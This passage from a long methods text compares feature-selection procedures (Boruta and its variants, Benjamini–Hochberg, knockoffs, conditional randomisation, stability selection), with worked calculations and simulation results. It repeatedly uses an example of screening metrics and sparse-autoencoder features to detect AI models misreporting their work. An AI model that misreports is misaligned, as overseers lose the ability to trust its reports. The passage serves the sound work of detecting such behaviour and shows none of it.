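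This is about 0.36 per dataset when h is 0.7, and about 0.7 when h is 0.5.

The same hits can give a more realistic p-value. The best shadow in each round corresponds to the highest statistic after one shuffle, so Phipson and Smyth's formula applies. A candidate with 70 hits in 100 rounds failed to beat the best shadow 30 times, so its p-value is (1 + 30)/(100 + 1), or 0.31. It would need at least 96 hits to get below 0.05. This calculation is valid only if all 200 candidates and their shadows stay in the table for every round, but Boruta removes candidates as it goes.

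### What the calculation leaves out

Removing candidates makes false confirmations more likely. With 200 candidates, the first rejections come at round 15, when Boruta drops every candidate without a hit. The best useless candidate is dropped then only if its importance is below the best shadow's score in all 15 rounds. Its importance and the 15 shadow scores are 16 draws from one distribution, so the chance that its importance is the lowest is 1/16. On average, about three useless candidates survive.

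The survivors then have far fewer shadows to beat, because Boruta copies only the columns still in the table, with a minimum of five shadows. If three candidates remain and Boruta copies each one twice, they compete against six shadows. A candidate that beat the best of 200 shadows in 20% of rounds would beat the best of six in about 95% (0.2 to the power 6/200), and would have over 80 hits by round 100. Under these assumptions, Boruta would confirm at least one useless candidate in most datasets, well above the 30% in the simpler calculation.

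Randomness in the forest has the opposite effect. With 400 columns, a typical candidate appears in only about 5 of 500 trees, so its importance can change a lot from round to round. If this noise were much larger than the chance variation in the sample, no useless candidate would keep beating the shadows, and Boruta would reject nearly all of them. Kursa advises using more trees when there are many candidates, since unstable scores often cause Boruta to miss informative ones. This is good advice, but adding trees also brings Boruta closer to the calculation's assumption that the data determine each candidate's importance.

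Correlation between candidates can make false confirmations less frequent but group them together. If the 200 columns were 20 groups of ten near-copies, the best real candidate would be the best of only 20 independent draws. But Boruta shuffles each copy separately, so the best shadow would still be the best of 200. In the calculation without removal, the chance of any false confirmation falls from 30% to about 3.5%. The average number of false confirmations stays at 0.36, because each error now confirms ten candidates at once.

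Simulation is therefore needed to estimate how often real runs go wrong. Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak (2019), in *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets*, found Boruta the most powerful method they compared, but the fast two-forest test of Janitza and colleagues was more robust when no candidate was informative. A researcher can also check a particular table by shuffling its labels and rerunning all of Boruta, several times. Kursa (2018), in *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns*, ran Boruta on a gene table with shuffled labels, and it still confirmed some candidates.

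### Lower thresholds

Boruta can also miss informative candidates when samples are small. In the misreporting example, the best of 200 shadows has an expected AUC of about 0.84, so if AUC is a rough guide to importance, a candidate with a true AUC of 0.8 will often fall below it. In the simulation study *Comparing the use of supervised machine learning variable selection methods*, nearly every method selected more candidates as the number of cases grew, and the effect was strongest for Boruta.

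PyPI's *boruta_py*, the Python version, lets the researcher lower the threshold from the best shadow's score (the 100th percentile) to a chosen percentile of the shadows' scores. According to the documentation, a lower percentile admits more false positives. At the 90th percentile, nearly 20 of 200 useless candidates would score above the threshold in most rounds, and under the assumptions of the earlier calculation Boruta would confirm them. EMD Group's *Boruta*, the documentation for another package, incorrectly describes a lower percentile as more conservative.

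Kaneko (2021), in *Examining variable selection methods for the predictive performance of regression models*, proposed r-Boruta, which adds a rule for choosing the percentile. Kaneko warned that in small samples shuffled copies are more likely to correlate with the label by chance, which raises the threshold and can make Boruta delete too many features. r-Boruta generates many random columns, finds the largest absolute correlation between any of them and the label, and multiplies it by 100 to get the percentile. For example, a largest correlation of 0.6 would set the threshold at the 60th percentile.

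As printed, this rule works against its purpose. It sets the strictest threshold for the smallest samples, because chance correlations are largest there. With 100,000 random columns, the percentile would be about 80 for 22 cases, 64 for 40 and 14 for 1,000. Even the 64th percentile is very lenient for screening, since about 70 of 200 useless candidates would exceed it.

The warning about small samples is correct, but it doesn't justify a lower threshold, because useless real candidates correlate with the label by chance just as strongly as shuffled copies do. A high score from the best shadow shows how well a useless candidate can score in a table of that size.

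Kaneko wanted to predict chemical properties, where a few useless columns may do little harm. The tests used eight datasets with as many random columns as real ones. On most of them, r-Boruta kept more random columns than standard Boruta, but its models tended to predict better. One exception was a dataset with 80 training compounds and 102 candidates, where r-Boruta kept more random columns and predicted worse. Kaneko concluded that losing an informative column matters more than keeping a useless one, but the reverse is true for someone who wants to claim that a particular metric tracks misreporting.

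Witherow, Diawara and colleagues (2024), in *Pilot Study to Discover Candidate Biomarkers for Autism*, analysed a table much like those in AI evaluation, with 220 measures of gaze and facial expression from 11 autistic and 11 neurotypical young people. Standard Boruta, with up to 1,000 rounds, confirmed one measure, the share of time that participants looked at an avatar's face while imitating its expression of disgust. The idealised calculation gives between 0.5 and 1 expected false confirmations for such a table even before any removals, so one confirmation is weak evidence. Witherow and colleagues present the measure as a candidate for larger studies and calculate the sample sizes these would need.

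The Python version also relaxes the correction for multiple tests. It first applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the candidates still in the table, then requires each p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the current round number. The second step corrects for testing the same candidates after every round, which the original ignores. In the misreporting example, a candidate would need 67 or 68 hits out of 100 instead of 70. Neither version corrects for reusing the same responses.

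### Other measures of importance

Boruta works with any method that gives each column a score. A researcher with very few misreports could therefore replace the standard permutation importance with the AUC-based version, which weights the two classes equally.

The Python version uses Gini importance, which favours candidates with many distinct values. Each shadow has the same values as its original, but every candidate has to score higher than the best shadow, not just its own. A sparse SAE feature is therefore compared with shuffled copies of response length, whose many distinct values inflate their importance and make the threshold too high for it.

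In *Novel GPU Boruta algorithms for feature selection from high-dimensional data*, Li, Gan and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Boruta that run on graphics processors, one using permutation importance and the other Gini importance. They simulated 10,000 cases with 50 candidate features, ten of which determined the outcome. The permutation version found all ten, while the Gini version missed one with a weak effect. They attribute the miss to inflated scores among the shadow features.

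They then replaced 99% of the values of one informative candidate with a constant. Both new versions and the original Boruta missed it. SAE features may have the same problem, since many of them are zero in almost every case. A feature that responds strongly to a rare behaviour may not be active often enough for a forest to use it.

Another simulation by Li and colleagues shows that Boruta can correctly confirm a column that is useful only for correcting another. They added columns that mixed informative candidates with useless ones. All three versions selected candidate 47, which had no effect on the outcome but was an ingredient of one of the mixtures. Li and colleagues count this as an error, but candidate 47 is weakly relevant by Nilsson's definition. The mixture contains information about the outcome that candidate 47 partly obscures, so knowing candidate 47 helps to recover it.

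The GPU versions mainly save money. On the simulated data, the permutation version took 3.5 minutes, while the original took 19.5 minutes on 128 processor cores. On a table of CT scans with 385 candidates, the permutation version took 98 minutes and the original took 26, but the permutation version still cost less because its hardware was cheaper to rent. Running time is rarely a concern with 40 responses.

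BorutaShap, another variant in their comparison, uses SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the candidates according to how much adding each one changes it, averaged over the possible orders of adding them. BorutaShap took between five and eight hours on three public datasets where the original took less than half an hour. On a dataset about household energy use, each selected 23 candidates. On a dataset about the popularity of news articles, the original selected 16 of 58 candidates and BorutaShap selected 5. Forests trained on either selection predicted popularity worse than a constant guess would, so confirmation by Boruta does not guarantee useful predictions.

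Some importance measures defeat Boruta's purpose of finding all relevant features. In *Wrapper Algorithm for All Relevant Feature Selection*, the previous edition of the manual, Kursa and Rudnicki (2025) strongly advise against using importance from XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. XGBoost tends to concentrate on a few features and ignore others that overlap with them, which turns Boruta into a search for a small predictive set.

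### Other kinds of copy

*Noise-Augmented Boruta* (Gharoun, Yazdanjoe and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise with the same standard deviation as the original column to each copy before shuffling it. It also replaces the forest with a small neural network and measures a column's importance by how much the network's performance on the training data falls when that column is disturbed. Gharoun and colleagues argue that more varied shadows are harder for the real candidates to outscore.

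The noise also makes the shadows less like the originals. A yes-or-no flag becomes a column of many distinct values, and an SAE feature that is usually zero gets a shadow that is almost never zero. *Auditing automated research assessment* gives the case for plain shuffling, which preserves each column's range, variance and sparsity. If a shadow differs from its original in these respects, that may affect the shadow's importance, so comparing the two no longer isolates the original's link with the label.

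A bigger weakness is that Gharoun and colleagues don't use a binomial test. They keep every candidate that gets at least one hit. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, with ordinary shuffled shadows and 100 rounds, at least one of 200 useless candidates would pass in 100 out of 101 datasets, and about five would pass on average.

Near-copies of a feature split their importance, so all of them may fall below the best shadow. Shuffling related columns together addresses this problem. *Auditing automated research assessment* puts strongly correlated indicators into blocks, with a minimum correlation of 0.6 between members, and shuffles each block as a unit both when making shadows and when measuring importance. A block's importance then includes the information its members share, but the result no longer shows which member matters.

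Shadow features require exchangeable rows, just as label shuffling does. When misreports cluster in a few prompts, a candidate feature that reflects the prompt's topic can score higher than the shadows only because it identifies those prompts. Witherow and colleagues write that Boruta does not require independent samples, but in a table like this it would treat a property of the prompts as a sign of misreporting.

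Even when rows are exchangeable, an ordinary shadow lacks its original's correlations with the other candidates. Sentence count can therefore score higher than every shadow only because it correlates with word count. Keeping it is correct when the goal is to find all relevant candidates, as it is in Boruta, but a Boruta hit is not evidence that a candidate is relevant given the others. Testing for conditional relevance requires knockoffs, which preserve the correlations between candidates.

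## Procedures that control the false discovery rate

Boruta does not limit the share of confirmed candidates that are useless. Several other procedures do limit this share, called the false discovery rate (FDR), or a related error. Each has conditions that a table with few minority cases may not meet, and some may be unable to select any candidate from such a table, however good it is.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

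Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the best-known of these procedures in 1995. It requires a target FDR, α, and a p-value for each of the m candidates. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank r with a limit of αr/m. The researcher then finds the largest r for which the p-value is within its limit and selects all candidates at ranks 1 through r.

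The table shows the six smallest of ten invented p-values. The other four are above 0.3. The target FDR is 10%. The last column gives the limits of a stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli (BY).

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
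| 5 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.060 | 0.0205 |

The third p-value is above its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but the fourth is within its own, so the procedure selects all four. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would require a p-value of 0.01 or less and select only the first two.

The limits come from estimating how many useless candidates will pass a cut-off. A useless candidate has a p-value of t or less with probability t, so with ten candidates, on average at most 10t useless ones will pass a cut-off of t. At a cut-off of 0.036, this bound is 0.36 candidates, or 9% of the four selected. At 0.034, it is 0.34 candidates, or 11% of the three selected, which is over the target.

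The guarantee applies to the whole list, averaged over many repetitions of the study, and does not carry over to part of the list. Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022) point out in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* that filtering the selected candidates can raise the FDR. A researcher who screens 200 candidates and reports only the selected SAE features can therefore exceed the target FDR.

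### Dependent candidates and invalid p-values

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent p-values. In 2001 Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended it to certain kinds of positive dependence and introduced the BY version, which controls the false discovery rate under any dependence. For m candidates, BY divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. The divisor is 2.93 for ten candidates and 5.88 for 200. BY selects only the first of the ten candidates in the table.

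BY can thus be stricter than Bonferroni, even though Bonferroni also works under any dependence and gives a stronger guarantee. With 200 candidates, the BY limit is higher than Bonferroni's only from rank 6 onwards, so a researcher who expects fewer than six discoveries has no reason to prefer BY.

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) write in *Panning for Gold* that the ordinary procedure usually stays within its target in practice, even with dependent p-values. They are more concerned that the share of false selections can vary greatly between datasets. In the extreme case of 200 useless columns made up of 20 independent groups of ten exact copies, a 10% target would mean no selections in nine datasets out of ten and at least ten useless selections in the other. The share of false selections would average exactly 10%, despite being 100% in the tenth dataset.

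The p-values must also be valid. In a simulation with 500 cases and 200 candidates, Candès and colleagues found that the usual logistic regression p-value for a useless candidate fell below 0.001 between 15 and 23 times as often as it should. In a larger simulation with a target FDR of 10%, applying Benjamini–Hochberg to such p-values gave an FDR above 50%. When candidates outnumber cases, as in the misreporting example, the usual logistic regression cannot produce p-values.

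Label permutation produces valid p-values in small tables. But when the statistic is each candidate's own AUC, the permutation test checks only marginal relevance, which is whether the candidate is related to the label when taken alone. The FDR is then the share of selected candidates that have no such relation. Sentence count would be a correct selection even if it predicted the label only because it correlates with word count.

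### The limit set by few cases

The number of possible label arrangements limits how small a permutation p-value can be, and this limit can stop these procedures from selecting anything. For example, a study might test 50 candidate metrics on 13 models, 3 of which show some behaviour. The labels can be arranged in 286 ways, so no exact one-sided p-value can be below 1/286, or about 0.0035. A candidate reaches this minimum only if it ranks all 3 minority models above the other 10, which is an AUC of 1. *Moment based gene set tests* (2014) describes the same limit in genetics.

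With 50 candidates, Bonferroni at the 0.05 level requires a p-value of at most 0.001. It cannot select anything here, because even a candidate that separates the classes perfectly has a p-value of 1/286, or 0.0035. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit at rank r is 0.001r, which first exceeds 0.0035 at rank 4. If no candidate is perfect, the limit must reach the next smallest p-value, 2/286 or 0.0070, which belongs to candidates that get one of the 30 pairs wrong. These candidates can be selected only as part of a list of at least seven. Perfect candidates need a list of at least four, so a single perfect metric among 49 useless ones would not be selected. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure would need 16 perfect candidates.

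This strictness is reasonable, since 50 independent useless metrics have a 16% probability of including at least one perfect separator by chance. But requiring four perfect separators offers little protection when metrics are near-copies of each other. If a useless metric separates the classes by luck, three close variants of it may do so too, and Benjamini–Hochberg would select all four.

Adding minority models lowers the smallest possible p-value the most. With 4 minority and 10 majority models, there are 1,001 arrangements, so this minimum is just below 0.001. With only 3 minority models, it would take 17 majority models to get below 0.001. In either case, Bonferroni would select only candidates with an AUC of 1.

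Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid when p-values can take only a few values, but *permApprox* (2026) notes that it can be too cautious. *DiscreteFDR* (2019), the documentation for a software package, describes procedures that reduce this caution by using the list of possible p-values. For example, an SAE feature active in only two of the 13 models cannot have a p-value below 11/286, or 0.038. It cannot pass a cut-off of 0.0035, so it need not count towards the expected number of false selections at that cut-off. If 30 of the 50 candidates were like this, roughly two perfect separators would be enough instead of four. The proof that these procedures control the FDR assumes independent p-values.

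Another approach pools the shuffled statistics of all the candidates. With 50 candidates and 286 arrangements, the pool has 14,300 values, so the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.00007. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) explains that pooling gives "compound" p-values, which are valid on average across the candidates but may be too small for some of them. *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values* (2026) proves limits on a related error rate for the pooled version, provided that values from different candidates do not coincide. AUC fails this condition because, with 3 and 10 cases, every candidate's AUC has the same 31 possible values. Pooling therefore leaves the smallest possible p-value for AUC at 0.0035. A difference in means would work, but the result would depend on whether the candidates' scales and distributions are comparable.

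### Knockoffs

Benjamini–Hochberg can control the FDR for conditional relevance only if the researcher has valid p-values for it, and these are hard to obtain. Knockoffs don't require p-values. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced them for linear models with normally distributed noise and more cases than candidates. Candès and colleagues then developed model-X knockoffs, which allow any relationship between candidates and label and any number of candidates. However, the researcher must know the joint distribution of the candidates, meaning how often each combination of their values occurs.

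A model-X knockoff has to meet two conditions. The researcher must create it without using the labels, and swapping any set of candidates with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. With three candidates, for example, swapping the second and third means that

(X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃) and (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃)

have the same distribution, where X̃ marks a knockoff. If word count and sentence count have a correlation of 0.9, the knockoff of sentence count must also have a correlation of 0.9 with word count.

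The researcher then trains one model on all the candidates and knockoffs together and measures the importance of each column. The statistic for candidate j is

Wⱼ = Zⱼ − Z̃ⱼ

where Zⱼ is the importance of the candidate and Z̃ⱼ that of its knockoff. The importance can come from a random forest or from the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. The only restriction is that the method must treat the two columns alike, so that swapping them changes the sign of Wⱼ and nothing else.

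For an uninformative candidate, that sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. Neither the candidate nor its knockoff has any connection with the label beyond what the other columns explain, so swapping the two leaves the joint distribution of the table and the labels unchanged but turns Wⱼ into −Wⱼ. Since this holds for any set of uninformative candidates, their signs are also independent of one another, whatever the sizes of the W values.

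Unlike Boruta's repeated rounds, this coin flip accounts for chance variation in the responses. But a single flip per candidate is weak evidence, so the method has to evaluate many candidates together.

It does this through a cut-off. At any cut-off t, about as many uninformative candidates have W ≤ −t as have W ≥ t, so the number of large negative values estimates the number of false selections. The version with exact FDR control, knockoff+, uses the smallest t for which

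(1 + number of candidates with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target FDR. It selects every candidate with W at or above that t. If 21 candidates have W ≥ 0.3 and one has W ≤ −0.3, the ratio is 2/21, or 0.095, which meets a target of 0.1. If lowering the cut-off to 0.2 gives 28 and 3, the ratio is 4/28, or 0.14. Unless some lower cut-off meets the target, knockoff+ selects the 21.

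The proof uses the same reasoning. Let R be the number of selected candidates, V the number of uninformative ones among them, and N the number of uninformative candidates with equally large negative values. The rule keeps (1 + N)/R at or below q, so the false share V/R is at most q × V/(1 + N). If k uninformative candidates lie beyond a fixed cut-off and their signs are coin flips, V/(1 + N) averages 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is below 1. Barber and Candès proved that the average is still at most 1 when the data determine the cut-off.

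### Ten selections or none

The added 1 keeps the numerator at 1 or more, so the ratio can fall to 0.1 only if the denominator includes at least 10 candidates. Knockoff+ with a target FDR of 0.1 therefore selects either nothing or at least 10 candidates. The minimum is 5 for a target of 0.2 and 20 for a target of 0.05. Luo and colleagues note that this minimum applies even when several candidates have p-values far below the Bonferroni threshold.

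If 6 of the 200 candidates in the misreporting example are informative and have the six largest W values, knockoff+ cannot select just those six. It almost always selects nothing unless the next four candidates by size also have positive signs, which has a probability of 1/16. A longer list can be selected despite a negative sign among these four, but this is very unlikely. Any selected list therefore contains at least four useless candidates, which make up at least 40% of it. The FDR still meets the target because the procedure selects nothing in about 15 of 16 datasets.

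Dropping the added 1 removes the minimum number of selections but weakens the guarantee, because the procedure then limits only a modified FDR, the average of V/(R + 1/q). With q at 0.1, a method that always selected exactly one useless candidate would have a modified FDR of 1/11, or about 0.09, which is within the limit. If all 200 candidates were useless, the version without the 1 would select something at least half the time, because it does so whenever the W with the largest absolute value is positive. The modified guarantee offers little protection for short lists, which most small studies produce.

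In a simulation by Luo and colleagues with 1,000 candidates, 10 of them informative, knockoffs found far more of the informative ones than Benjamini–Hochberg at a target of 20% but failed at lower targets. Their remedy, calibrated knockoffs, gives every unselected candidate a second test. Ordinary knockoffs often select nothing, so they make fewer errors than the target allows, and the second test uses the remaining allowance. Calibrated knockoffs select everything that ordinary knockoffs do, and sometimes more, with the same FDR limit. The main version assumes a linear model with at least twice as many cases as candidates, but Luo and colleagues also describe a version for model-X knockoffs.

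### Why the joint distribution matters

A knockoff should differ from its original as much as the swap condition allows, so that the fitted model shows which of the two matters. This is difficult when the candidates are strongly correlated with each other. If two normally distributed candidates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard construction can make each uncorrelated with its own knockoff. If their correlation is 0.9, each has a correlation of 0.8 with its knockoff. W is then almost as likely to be negative as positive, even for an informative candidate.

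Candès and colleagues faced this problem in a study of Crohn's disease with 377,749 genetic markers. They grouped the strongly correlated markers, tested one representative of each group, and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the same data. As with shadows shuffled in blocks, selecting a group does not show which of its members matters.

When candidates outnumber cases, the correlations are also hard to estimate. Two hundred candidates have 19,900 pairwise correlations. With 200 columns and only 40 rows, some columns are always exact combinations of others, even if they are not in the wider population. Knockoffs that reproduce these apparent relationships have to be exact copies of the originals, so every W is zero and the procedure selects nothing.

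Researchers can use a smoother estimate of the correlations, but then the knockoffs match the true distribution only approximately. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) calculates how much this can raise the FDR. It uses a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how easily someone who knew the true distribution could tell each candidate's real column from its knockoff. If this measure is at most ε for every uninformative candidate, the FDR is at most q × e^ε. With a target of 10%, an ε of 0.1 gives a limit of about 11% and an ε of 0.5 gives 16.5%. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound, so no general method can do much better. The measure adds up over the labelled cases, so a larger labelled sample needs a more accurate estimate of the distribution.

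That limit allows for the worst possible choice of importance measure, and ordinary choices may do much better. In a simulation with 800 cases and 1,500 normally distributed candidates, Candès and colleagues used estimated correlations with errors almost as large as the correlations. The FDR never exceeded its 10% target. Estimates that followed the sample too closely made the procedure more conservative, so it selected fewer candidates.

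Assuming the wrong shape of distribution is more dangerous. Barber and colleagues cite cases where knockoffs matched the means and correlations of heavy-tailed data but still failed to control the FDR. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (Blesch, Watson and Wright, 2022) questions using normal knockoffs for categories and other discrete values, and recommends sequential knockoffs, which were designed for tables that mix numbers and categories. SAE features raise the same concern, because a normal knockoff, like a noisy shadow, is almost never zero even when its original usually is. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) relied on a normal approximation of this kind after cutting 32,768 features to 512 so that the 4,096 cases would outnumber them.

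Unlabelled cases can help, because estimating the joint distribution does not require labels. For normally distributed candidates, Barber and colleagues show that the number of unlabelled cases should be well above

n × s × (log p)²

where n is the number of labelled cases, p the number of candidates and s the largest number of nonzero entries in any column of the inverse covariance matrix, which records the direct relationships between candidates. With 40 labelled responses, 200 candidates and no candidate directly related to more than four others, s is 5 and the product is about 5,600. A language model can generate that many responses cheaply, and automatic graders can score them. There is no comparable supply when each row is a separately trained model.

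The unlabelled responses can contain a different share of misreports than the labelled set. Given the other candidates, an uninformative candidate has the same distribution among misreports as among ordinary responses, so changing the share of misreports does not change that distribution. This matters because researchers often add examples of a rare behaviour to their labelled set.

### The conditional randomisation test

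A researcher who knows the joint distribution can also compute an ordinary p-value for conditional relevance, using what Candès and colleagues call the conditional randomisation test. To test sentence count, the researcher replaces its column with random values drawn from its distribution given the other candidates. A 900-word response, for example, gets a sentence count plausible for a long response. The researcher recomputes the importance of sentence count, repeats this many times, and applies Phipson and Smyth's formula, with simulated columns in place of shuffled labels. If sentence count adds no information beyond the other candidates, the real column is one more draw from the same distribution as the simulated columns.

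Each candidate has its own p-value, so there is no minimum of ten selections. A researcher can apply Bonferroni and select a single candidate. The researcher can also use Benjamini–Hochberg, but the p-values may be dependent in ways that its proof doesn't cover.

The test's disadvantage is its computing time. In a simulation with 400 cases and 600 candidates, Candès and colleagues found that it detected somewhat more of the informative candidates than knockoffs did, but it took about three years of computing on a single processor, compared with six hours for knockoffs. Computing time is much less of a problem with small tables. The 3,999 repetitions that Bonferroni requires for each of 200 candidates come to about 800,000 model fits. If fitting a simple model to 40 responses takes a hundredth of a second, the whole job takes a little over two hours.

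These p-values can fall below the minimum set by the number of label arrangements. With 3 minority and 10 majority models, that minimum is about 0.0035, but a test based on the difference in means could give a p-value far below it. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumed distribution, including its rare extreme values, which 13 models provide almost no way to check.

### Stability selection

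Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, take a different approach that requires neither p-values nor a model of the candidates. The researcher draws a random half of the cases, runs any selection method on it, and repeats this about 100 times. The final list contains the candidates selected in at least a share π of the halves. If the method selects q candidates on average from each half (here q is a count, not a target FDR) and there are p candidates in total, then

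expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

The bound follows from pairing halves that share no cases. If the method is no worse than guessing and treats all useless candidates alike, it selects a given useless candidate from one half with probability at most q/p. The other half contains different cases, so the method selects the candidate from both with probability at most (q/p)². A candidate selected in a share π of all halves must be selected from both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the pairs, which is 80% when π is 90%. By Markov's inequality, a given useless candidate reaches this share with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Summing over at most p useless candidates gives the bound.

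With 200 candidates and π at 0.9, selecting the 12 candidates with the highest AUC in each half limits the expected number of false selections to 0.9. To bring this limit below 0.05, which also keeps the family-wise error rate below 5%, the researcher can select at most two in each half. This is very demanding in the misreporting example, where a half contains only three misreports on average. In such a half, about ten of 200 useless candidates would have an AUC above 0.8 by chance, so a candidate with a true AUC of 0.8 would rarely be among the top two, let alone in 90% of the halves.

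Stability selection performed well in a dataset with more cases. Meinshausen and Bühlmann took data on 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples and shuffled the values of all but six genes. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes selected were unshuffled. A version that added random variation to the lasso ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled gene.

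The assumption that the method treats all useless candidates alike often fails in real tables. If word count is informative, a ranking by AUC will also select sentence count in most halves, even if sentence count adds nothing beyond word count. This is a false selection for someone interested in conditional relevance, and the bound does not account for it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may not satisfy the assumption, although the bound held up well in their examples.

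*Variable selection with error control* (2011), by Shah and Samworth, introduced a version that always uses both halves of each split. With this change, the original bound holds for any number of splits, even one. They also proved bounds that do not need the two assumptions. As *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains, these bounds limit a different error: the expected number of selected candidates that the method has a low probability of selecting from a random half. The method has a high probability of selecting sentence count because it tracks word count, so selecting it would not be an error under this definition. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) tries to exclude such candidates by adding random noise to the columns before each fit, and it extends the Shah–Samworth bound to this procedure.

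### What each guarantee covers and requires

All of these guarantees need independent cases, or a permutation scheme that respects any groups, such as responses to the same prompt.

| Procedure | Error it limits | Relevance it tests | Main requirements | Difficulty with few cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg | FDR | The kind that the p-values test | Valid p-values that are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence | Permutation p-values may be unable to reach the limits |
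| Benjamini–Yekutieli | FDR | The kind that the p-values test | Valid p-values with any dependence | Limits are 5.88 times lower for 200 candidates |
| Model-X knockoff+ | FDR | Conditional | The joint distribution of the candidates | Selects nothing or at least 10 candidates at a target of 0.1 |
| Conditional randomisation test | False-positive rate of each test; a list needs a further correction | Conditional | The distribution of each candidate given the others | Very small p-values depend on an assumed distribution that few cases can check |
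| Stability selection | Expected number of false selections | Depends on the selection method | A method that is no worse than guessing and treats useless candidates alike | Each half has only about half of the minority cases |

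## Simulations in which the right answer is known

In a simulation, the researcher decides which candidates are informative, generates data to match, and counts each method's mistakes. Degenhardt, Seifert and Szymczak compared six screening methods this way. Four are described above: Boruta, the fast two-forest test (which they call Vita), and two versions of the label-shuffling test. One version requires a candidate's real importance to exceed its importance in every one of 500 shuffled runs. The other, Altmann's, fits a normal curve to the candidate's importance in 50 shuffled runs.

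The fifth method, recursive feature elimination, repeatedly drops the least important tenth of the candidates and trains a new forest. It then keeps a set of candidates that predicts about as well as the best set found. The sixth, r2VIM, trains 20 forests on the same data and keeps a candidate only if, in every forest, its importance is at least three times the size of the most negative importance in the table.

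### 5,000 candidates and 100 cases

In the first study, each dataset had 100 cases and 5,000 candidates. The outcome was numeric and depended on three hidden variables. The candidates included ten or fifty noisy copies of each of these variables, so 30 or 150 candidates were informative. The copies ranged from nearly exact to quite noisy. Three more groups of candidates were copies of hidden variables with no effect on the outcome, and the rest were independent noise. The methods ran on 50 datasets of each type.

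With 30 informative candidates, the methods typically found about 60% of them. Recursive elimination and Altmann's test had a median false discovery rate of zero, while r2VIM's was nearly 9%. These rates are not a fair comparison of the methods, because Degenhardt and colleagues chose the settings to make the rates similar in this version of the study.

When 150 candidates were informative, Boruta found 79% of them, the two-forest test 62% and recursive elimination 7%. Recursive elimination would be expected to find few, because it selects a small set that predicts well and drops near-copies. Only r2VIM had a median false discovery rate above zero.

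The results behind these averages differed greatly between candidates. The methods found the best copies of the first hidden variable in every dataset, but found copies of the third in fewer than one in ten.

In a second study, Degenhardt and colleagues simulated 200 cases, 100 in each class, with 12,592 candidate genes whose correlations were estimated from breast cancer gene data. They made 200 of the genes informative by shifting their averages in one class by 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 units of expression. No method selected any gene with a shift of 0.5. Every method except recursive elimination always selected the genes with a shift of 3, and Boruta did best at shifts of 1 and 2. The researchers could not measure false selections, because every gene was strongly correlated with at least one other and might therefore carry information about the label.

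Konukoglu and Ganz also tested Altmann's method on artificial data and compared it with their own, which counts how often the forest splits on a candidate and calculates how often it would do so by chance. Their method made about as many false selections as Altmann's and missed fewer informative candidates, both when the candidates were independent and when they had correlations copied from brain scans.

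### Runs with nothing to find

Degenhardt and colleagues also generated datasets in which none of the 5,000 candidates was informative. The median number of false selections was 10 for the 500-shuffle test and 0 for the two-forest test. Boruta selected 4 or 5 candidates on average, although its significance level was 0.01.

The result for the 500-shuffle test matches Phipson and Smyth's formula. A useless candidate beats all 500 shuffled runs with probability 1/501, so about 10 out of 5,000 useless candidates should do so by chance. The test worked correctly, but its threshold was far too lenient for 5,000 candidates.

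The two-forest test also had a cut-off of zero, so a candidate had to score higher than the absolute value of the most negative score. If the scores of useless candidates are symmetrical around zero, the largest score in absolute terms is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test should therefore select nothing in about half of all datasets, and one candidate on average. A median of zero selections is consistent with this, so it does not show that the test rarely makes mistakes.

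Boruta made far more errors than the simplest version of the idealised calculation predicts. That version keeps all candidates in the table and gives between 0.3 and 0.4 false confirmations per dataset after 100 rounds, whether there are 200 or 5,000 candidates.

Removal of candidates probably explains most of the gap. With 5,000 candidates, the first rejections come at round 19, and the average number of useless candidates with at least one hit by then is

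1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/19 ≈ 3.5

These survivors are then compared with only a few shadow features, so Boruta would confirm nearly all of them. The estimate of 3.5 is close to the observed four or five. Some of this agreement may be luck, but each forest had 10,000 trees, which keeps importance scores steady from round to round, as the calculation requires.

Boruta did better when some candidates were informative. With 150 informative candidates, it made no false selections in at least half of the datasets, which the calculation does not predict. One likely reason is that most of the forest's splits use informative candidates. The importance of an uninformative candidate then depends more on the randomness of the forest, so it cannot consistently exceed the importance of the shadow features. For a researcher with 200 speculative metrics, the runs with no informative candidates may be more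 relevant.

### A rare class

None of these datasets had a rare class. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix varied the size of the minority class in their study of AUC-based importance. They used 65 independent, normally distributed candidates, 15 of them informative. In the minority class, they raised the average of five informative candidates by 1 standard deviation, five by 0.75 and five by 0.5. These strong, moderate and weak candidates have true AUCs of about 0.76, 0.70 and 0.64. The researchers generated 100 datasets for each combination of sample size (100, 500 or 1,000) and minority share (from 50% to 1%).

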